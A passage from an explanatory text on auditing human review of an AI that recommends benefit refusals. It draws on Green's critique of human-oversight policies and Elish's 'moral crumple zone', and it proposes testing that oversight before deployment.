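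The invented office could agree to pay a fixed fee whatever the conclusion, and give the auditor the right to publish it. The contract should guarantee the auditor access to the logs, private interviews with reviewers and a way to plant test claims. The office also needs matching terms in its contract with the AI supplier, because it can't grant access to a system that the supplier controls. An auditor who finds a fault can explain its cause, but shouldn't both design the remedy for pay and judge whether it worked.

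### When oversight protects the system instead of the public

Even a well-run audit leaves open whether an organisation should rely on human reviewers at all. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and argued that they wrongly assume people can reliably do the checking expected of them. In Green's reading, most evidence shows that people can't. The policies therefore give flawed systems unearned legitimacy, because officials can answer any criticism of the software by pointing to the person who reviews it.

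Green's example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial score for the risk of reoffending when sentencing, provided they kept their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score can only improve sentences by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use it if it may not change any.

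Madeleine Clare Elish, whose work Green cites, makes a related argument about blame. She calls the human operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the operator takes the blame when something goes wrong, despite having little control over it, and that this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

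Green sees this pattern in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In the invented office, the log shows which reviewer confirmed each wrongful refusal, but not which manager set the workload at 120 claims a day. This is a good reason to include the cause in the specimen finding as well as the detection rate.

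One reply is that the evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. Green mentions a study of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors, and accepts that better design could improve oversight, though by an unknown amount. The invented office is another mixed case, since its reviewers reduce daily errors from 60 to 47, a much smaller reduction than the office's procedure implies.

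Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and show that the planned oversight works before deploying it. The proposal wouldn't remove the reviewers or ban all algorithms. Developers would first run inexpensive experiments with members of the public, then test the professionals who will use the system. The agency would publish the evidence and a plan for continued monitoring, and would need approval from the public or an elected body to proceed. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, surveillance technology already needs similar approval from the city council.

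This would put the burden of proof in the right place. If the invented office had run its seeded-error test on a copy of the system before signing the contract, it would probably have discovered the low detection rate before anyone lost a benefit. But small agencies may lack the money and skills for such tests. A trial can also overstate how well people will check once they are used to the AI, so early testing can't replace later audits.

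Neither kind of test can show whether a use is acceptable. Green points out that more effective oversight could make an unjust system harder to oppose. The auditor should state in the report that an unqualified conclusion about the office's reviewers does not establish that an AI should recommend refusing benefits at all.

The argument about blame has limits too. Green would still hold reviewers responsible when they could reasonably have been expected to do the job. A reviewer who misses an error on a busy Monday, with two minutes per claim, has a good defence, unlike one who confirms refusals on a quiet afternoon without opening the file.
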